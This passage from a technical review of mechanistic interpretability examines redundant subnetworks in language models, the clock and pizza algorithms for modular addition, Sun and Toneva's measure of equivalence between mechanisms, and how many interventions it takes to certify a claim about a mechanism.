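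Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The answer flips when the model's margin, its score for "Scar" minus its score for "Simba", falls below zero.

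| Model | Full group flips the answer | Two subsets with no shared neuron each flip it | Smallest subset that flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 questions | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 questions | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 questions | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Random groups of 12 never flipped an answer. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their margins alone and did not have the models write out answers, so the counts in the middle column are less certain than those for the full groups.

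Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Among the questions whose answer the full group could flip, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with an initial margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

This pattern could arise if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets that can do it. If the margin is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven chosen from 12 must share at least two. Yavuz found that the effects did roughly add up, with an additive model explaining 84% to 90% of the variation in a typical question. The separate subsets may therefore be parts of one ADDER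 arrangement rather than two copies of a mechanism.

Yavuz also found neurons that passed the usual tests but showed no sign of carrying relevant information. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to 0 reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Similarly, an XOR gate that serves as an inverter needs a constant 1 on one input. Cutting that wire spoils the output, although the wire carries no information about the data.

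The neurons for the two-step questions were more specific, with much weaker effects on other questions than on their own. But inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question still typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

The study is small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model, and Yavuz changed activations only at the last position in the prompt. Yavuz also selected neurons with strong individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. A search beyond the chosen 12 might find more alternative subnetworks.

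### Resampling the prompts

The subnetwork that researchers find also depends on the prompts they use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) propose treating a subnetwork as an estimate from a sample. They tested EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters instead of removing each one in turn. They ran it on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with tasks about names, verb agreement and choosing a later year.

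They varied the prompts in three ways. In bootstrap resampling, they drew prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the same size. They also generated fresh sets of prompts and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased the originals.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap of subnetworks | Average disagreement with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 56.1% | 44.0% |
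| Fresh prompts of the same kind | 79.0% | 30.0% |
| Paraphrases | 79.9% | 15.0% |

The subnetworks from bootstrap resampling varied most, but they were also the least accurate. A subnetwork whose output differs from the full model's on 44% of prompts is a poor explanation of the model, and the difference between two such subnetworks may have nothing to do with redundancy. The mismatch was even larger for the name task in one Llama model, where different settings of the method gave subnetworks of 3 to 12 connections whose outputs differed from the full model's at least 69% of the time.

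The method may be partly responsible, because EAP-IG scores connections separately and the highest-scoring ones may not form a working subnetwork. On the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of models with more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99% with subnetworks of the same size.

The results for GPT-2 small are more informative because its subnetworks fitted better. Their overlaps clustered around several values, which suggests that the search was converging on a few distinct solutions rather than varying at random. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend that researchers routinely report how much a subnetwork changes under resampling, and suggest studying the whole distribution of subnetworks rather than a single one.

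### Redundancy, search artefacts or too much detail

The search method determines which subnetwork researchers find, and it clearly causes much of the variety. But it can't explain why so many different subnetworks work. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three searches for the same frequency band, yet each subnetwork worked about as well on prompts from the other searches as on those from its own. If only one set of connections could do the task, a search that missed it would return a subnetwork that failed.

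One reason researchers find alternative subnetworks is that the tests are often easy to pass. Chen, Jin and colleagues compared two goals for a search program on the name task. When a subnetwork only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. The stricter goal also produced larger subnetworks, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that some alternatives match the model on the tested answer but on little else.

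Another reason may be that individual connections are too fine a level of description. Subnetworks A and B share 4.1% of their connections but 64.2% of their components. Much of the component overlap would be expected by chance, since each subnetwork uses about 70% of the model's components and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The copying task gives better support, because the connections common to all conditions included most of the heads that carry out a known two-step method. One kind of head marks each word with the word before it, and another uses these marks to find what followed the current word the last time it appeared. A description in terms of those two steps stays the same even when many of the connections around them change.

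A coarser description can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to every condition alone gave only 12% accuracy. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, because the model could then use connections that the search had not selected. A coarse description is safer if it specifies what each component contributes, as the two-step account does, instead of only listing the components.

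The remaining possibility is that the model contains several routes to the same answer. If it has exactly two independent routes, removing either one should do little harm, but removing both should stop the behaviour. The OR connections described by Chen, Yang and colleagues come close to this pattern, and backup heads show that a model can also recover by changing which parts it uses. Subnetworks A and B do not fit this two-route pattern, because removing either one breaks the task. The evidence for redundancy is therefore good for individual heads and connections but much weaker for complete subnetworks.

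## When two networks have the same mechanism

If two separately trained networks use the same mechanism, an explanation of one also explains the other, and researchers can study a small model in place of a large one. To check whether the mechanisms match, they first have to decide what counts as the same. Modular addition, a standard test problem in interpretability, is a case where the answer can depend on that decision.

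### Two ways to add around a circle

Modular addition adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 is 1. Networks that learn this task often represent the numbers as points around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that start from such a circle. One is the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in trained networks, and the other is a new one called the pizza algorithm.

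On a 12-hour circle each number is 30° from the next, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, which its attention mechanism can do.

The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points. The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1), so the midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15°. The numbers 7 and 6 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 195°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name. The network has to treat opposite directions alike, which requires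 absolute values but no multiplication. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Both algorithms score each possible answer c and output the one with the highest score. On the 12-hour circle, the clock's score is cos(30° × (a + b − c)). The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(15° × (a − b))|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

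| Sum | Clock: score of the right answer | Clock: lead over the next answer | Pizza: score of the right answer | Pizza: lead over the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. In a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues trained to add modulo 59, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

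Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. The first is low when the score of the right answer depends mainly on the difference between the inputs, as in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for a network whose attention they fixed at a constant and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. The second compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input's representation. The responses were 99% alike in the first network and 33% alike in the second. When they varied the strength of attention gradually, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, although some may have combined the two. Only about a third of their one-layer networks used circles.

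A formula that fits a network's scores well is, by itself, only weak evidence that the network uses the corresponding algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variation in scores generated by a pure pizza algorithm, and that the pizza formula explains the same share for a pure clock algorithm. An analyst who tried only one formula could easily accept the wrong algorithm.

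### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this with breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving further out. Programmers can write it with different data structures, and the resulting machine code may look very different, but it is still breadth-first search.

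The shared algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which one modular sum can be replaced with several sums that have smaller moduli. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 4. Modulo 3 the sum is 1 + 0 = 1, and modulo 4 it is 2 + 3 = 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so the answer is 1.

This exact method is not available for 59, which is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version in which each circle narrows the answer down to a group of neighbouring numbers. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had three main circles, on which neighbouring numbers differed by 7, 20 and 4. If the answer is 10, the first circle points to 3, 10 and 17, the second to 49, 10 and 30, and the third to 6, 10 and 14. Only 10 is in all three groups. (The groups in a real network are wider, and units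 respond most strongly near the middle.)

McCracken and colleagues also prove that a few randomly chosen circles are enough, even for a large modulus n, to give the right answer a clear lead with reasonable probability. For n = 59, four circles give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. Doubling n raises the number of circles needed by only about 0.6.

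The evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as predicted. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the first-layer units' responses with simple waves fitted to them, and across a wide range of training settings this did not reduce accuracy. For n = 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured circles that matched its factors, as one would expect from the exact theorem.

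The shared algorithm is abstract, but it still excludes networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, which used about n/2 circles, far more than the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues can reduce this to a small number of circles by adding a layer or a learned representation, but they don't know why this happens. Their assumption that each unit settles on one circle is also uncertain. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that this does not always happen in a network with only one unit, although the networks McCracken and colleagues studied were all much larger.

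### A verdict that changes with the level of description

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, makes the stronger claim that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice. It examines the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published, and looks at the signals entering all the first-layer units associated with one circle, for every pair of numbers. In both networks, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. The supposed clock network therefore contained the pizza's characteristic shape. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with constant attention and those with ordinary attention were again nearly indistinguishable by this method.

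Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the two inputs side by side instead of adding them first. The first layer of these networks keeps four coordinates, two for each input, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They still count the disc and the torus as one family, because adding the inputs' coordinates turns the torus into the disc. But adding them can lose information. On the 12-hour circle, 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 have different answers but the same midpoint, so only the four separate coordinates distinguish them.

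| What is compared | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers to every sum | Same |
| Abstract algorithm | Same |
| Formula for combining the inputs | Different |
| Shape formed by the signals entering the first layer | Same |
| Whether the right answer's score depends strongly on a − b | Different |

A more detailed description doesn't always reveal more differences. Two XOR circuits can have the same truth table but different gates, whereas the modular addition networks have first layers that look alike but output scores that behave differently. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* are also hard to classify using Zhong and colleagues' first measure. Their values of 0.976 to 0.990 suggest a clock, but a torus could produce similar values because it also makes the output scores nearly independent of a − b.

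Researchers have not agreed on whether the clock and the pizza are the same mechanism. In 2026 Memana still described them as qualitatively different, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) described all the known addition algorithms as unified. Both descriptions are useful. Researchers can use the abstract algorithm to predict how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus, but they have to know whether a network relies on midpoints to predict which sums it will get wrong when damaged.

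### How many parts carry the answer

A simpler way to compare two networks is to count the parts that carry a particular piece of information. He and colleagues, whose work on integrated information came up earlier, also did this for 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, that they trained to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. An XOR gate and one flip-flop can do the same job.

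He and colleagues used interchange interventions to find the units that carry this information. Suppose a network has processed 101, which contains an even number of 1s. The experimenter replaces the activations of some hidden units with those from a run on 100, which contains an odd number, and then feeds in 110. If the chosen units carry the parity, the network should now output "odd", because 100 followed by 110 contains three 1s. He and colleagues tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of three-bit inputs and recorded the size of the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

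All 30 networks performed the task perfectly, but ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. During training, the number one network needed fell from four to three between two saved versions, although both versions had 100% accuracy.

He and colleagues did a similar experiment with six language models of the same size and design, on the task of choosing the name that appears only once in a prompt. One was OpenAI's original GPT-2 small. The other five were trained with the same recipe and differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random details. The first two columns of figures below give the highest success rate for any two and any three attention heads, out of the 14 most influential in each model. The last three give the number of heads needed to exceed different thresholds.

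| Model | Best two heads | Best three heads | Needed for 90% | Needed for 95% | Needed for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The five seed models match at 90%, differ at 95% and match again at 98%. Their success rates differ at every threshold, but the choice of threshold determines whether small differences make the models count as "same" or "different". The difference between the seed models and GPT-2 small depends less on that choice, because no two heads in GPT-2 small come close to 90%.

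In each seed model, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient at the 90% threshold. By contrast, researchers have found many alternative subnetworks by searching for individual connections. In four of the five models, the pair had one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, counting from 0. The heads' numbers within a layer differed between models, but those numbers are as arbitrary as the order of the hidden units in an XOR network.

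The number of heads is only a rough guide to a network's mechanism, because two networks could use the same method but spread one signal over different numbers of units. Two networks with the same number of heads could also compute the answer in different ways.

### Equivalence as a match between sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the many-to-many relation between explanations and subnetworks that Méloux and colleagues found. Since one subnetwork can fit several explanations, matching a single pair of subnetworks is not enough. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The definition has four steps:

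1. Choose which parts of the network the interpretation can refer to, and which ways of matching those parts to its variables are allowed.
2. An interpretation is a simpler causal model that gives the network's outputs on the task and responds in a corresponding way when someone intervenes on the parts.
3. An implementation of that interpretation is any version of the network, with any weights, for which an allowed match exists.
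4. Collect all the implementations of each interpretation and compare the two sets.

If the sets are not identical, we can measure how far apart they are. Each implementation in either set has a distance to the nearest implementation in the other set. The largest of these distances, called the Hausdorff distance, is the distance between the interpretations.

The two-case and OR–NAND formulas for XOR are a small example. Suppose each network has two hidden units that output 0 or 1, and each unit must carry one intermediate value of the formula.

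| Formula | Intermediate values for the inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|
| (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B) | 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| (A OR B) AND (A NAND B) | 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Either unit can carry either value, so each formula has two possible arrangements. The distance between two arrangements is the number of their eight values that differ. Every arrangement of the first formula is at distance 4 from every arrangement of the second, so the formulas are not equivalent. Swapping the first formula's two halves, to give (NOT A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B), leaves its set of arrangements unchanged, so the distance between those two versions is 0.

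Whether two interpretations are equivalent depends on how much detail they can specify. If they can refer only to the inputs and the final output, every network that computes XOR implements both formulas, so the formulas are equivalent. At the other extreme, an interpretation that specifies every weight has a single implementation and is equivalent only to itself. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition of equivalence would be useless without a chosen level of detail, so they include that choice in their definition. Philosophers face the same choice when they ask whether two brains realise the same mental state.

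Counting differing values is too crude for real networks, because just swapping the two hidden units of the two-case network also gives a distance of 4. Sun and Toneva instead measure how well a linear formula can predict each network's activations from the other's. Swapping units does not affect this measure, but the two XOR designs still differ on it, because no formula can recover "A but not B" from OR and NAND.

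### Testing equivalence without an explanation

Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation in a large model, so Sun and Toneva's program, Congruity, works with samples. It makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, on the assumption that the interpretation stays the same. It then tests whether a variant of the first model is more similar to another variant of that model than to a variant of the second. If the two models share an interpretation, this should be true about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0.6 if it is true 70% of the time and 0 if it is always true. Congruity repeats the test with the models swapped and averages the two scores. Researchers can use it without knowing either model's interpretation.

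Sun and Toneva first tested the program on a case where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. For each algorithm they made 100 transformers with two to six layers. Congruity was high for pairs of transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs with one transformer from each broad group, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

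They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier researchers had analysed these models by hand and reported that the two families use different subnetworks, each consistent across model sizes. The congruity scores matched this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this is right, someone who wants to understand how Pythia-2.8B does the task could study the far smaller Pythia-160M.

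The language-model result is less secure than the first test. Models in one family share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to this task. Two of the Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why. Theiss and colleagues' work on XOR is another reason for caution, since they changed how similar two networks looked by adding units that didn't affect the output.

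In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next word or symbol in ordinary text, and naming a word's part of speech. The overall score was 0.48. It was higher when the next symbol was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which depend mostly on grammar, and close to the overall score for prepositions and articles. This pattern makes sense, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 predicts a full stop, because congruity can indicate that two processes are alike without showing what either of them is. Researchers still have to work out one of them by other means.

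### The cost of establishing a claim

Any experiment on a language model covers only some of the possible prompts, so a claim about the model's mechanism could be wrong by chance. He et al. ask which claims a finite experiment can establish and how many interventions it needs. They define a "certificate" as a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert a claim. The probability of asserting a false claim under this rule must be at most a chosen α, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs.

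The number of interventions needed depends on how hard it is to distinguish the actual mechanism from one that would make the claim false. Each possible mechanism gives a probability for every outcome of an intervention. The information distance from the actual mechanism to another measures how much these probabilities differ. It is the average evidence per trial for the actual mechanism over the other. D* is this distance from the actual mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false, when the experimenter chooses the most informative mix of interventions. He and colleagues prove that a certificate sure to assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* interventions on average, where log is the natural logarithm.

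Suppose the claim is that some set of three hidden units carries the parity with a success rate above 90%, and that the best set's true rate is 94%. The nearest mechanism that would falsify the claim has a rate of exactly 90%. A success is 0.94/0.90 ≈ 1.044 times as likely under the true mechanism as under the false one, and a failure is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 times as likely. The average evidence per trial is therefore:

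D* = 0.94 × log(1.044) + 0.06 × log(0.6) ≈ 0.0102

With α = 5%, log(1/α) ≈ 3.00, so the minimum is about 293 interventions. The best method that He and colleagues tried took a median of 1,280, partly because the experimenter doesn't know in advance which set of units is best.

Certifying a claim takes more interventions when the true success rate is closer to the threshold. If the rate is 92% instead of 94%, the minimum rises from 293 to about 1,260, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. In the language models, certifying that two heads are enough in seed 81, where the best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time, took a median of 391 interventions. Certifying that three are enough in GPT-2 small, where the best three succeeded 90.5% of the time, took 93,916.

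Researchers often skip this step. They measure success on a batch of prompts and report whatever the result suggests. He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It led them to accept the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

### Claims that experiments can and can't settle

The number of interventions needed to test a claim also depends on its logical form. An experimenter can show that at most three heads are needed by finding one set of three that works, but showing that no smaller set would do means ruling out every single head and every pair. He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Ruling out the single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

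When both kinds of certificate succeed, they give the exact number of heads. In one family of models, recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but exactly three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions. All three models recalled the capitals almost perfectly. An experimenter can therefore show that models with the same behaviour differ in how many heads they need, and can estimate beforehand how much work this will take. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of a given size is enough, and 89% of those 220 took an amount of work within the range they had predicted.

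Some claims have a D* of 0, which means that no number of trials can establish them. This happens when a mechanism that would falsify the claim gives exactly the same results in every experiment the researcher can do. For example, someone who can only supply inputs to an XOR network and read its output can never establish that it uses the two-case design. Access to the hidden units solves the problem, because silencing one of them has different effects in the two-case and OR–AND networks.

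For a similar reason, experiments cannot establish exact sameness. Suppose a researcher claims that a set of heads has exactly the same success rate in two models. Even if this is true, the rates could have differed by an amount too small for any given experiment to detect, so D* is 0. The researcher can establish that the rates differ by less than two percentage points, or that they differ by more. An experiment can therefore support a claim of "same mechanism" only if the claim states a tolerance as well as a level of description.

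A certificate also covers only the claim the experimenter wrote down. The prompts in the GPT-2 experiments came from 12 templates and 149 names, and the success rates might differ in ordinary text. A certified set of heads carries the information that determines the answer, but the heads may have passed that information on rather than computed it.

Sun and Toneva's equivalence is especially hard to establish because it concerns every possible implementation. A single network that implements the first interpretation but not the second would refute it. Congruity used ten variants of each language model, so a high score supports equivalence but does not rule out an exception among other possible variants.
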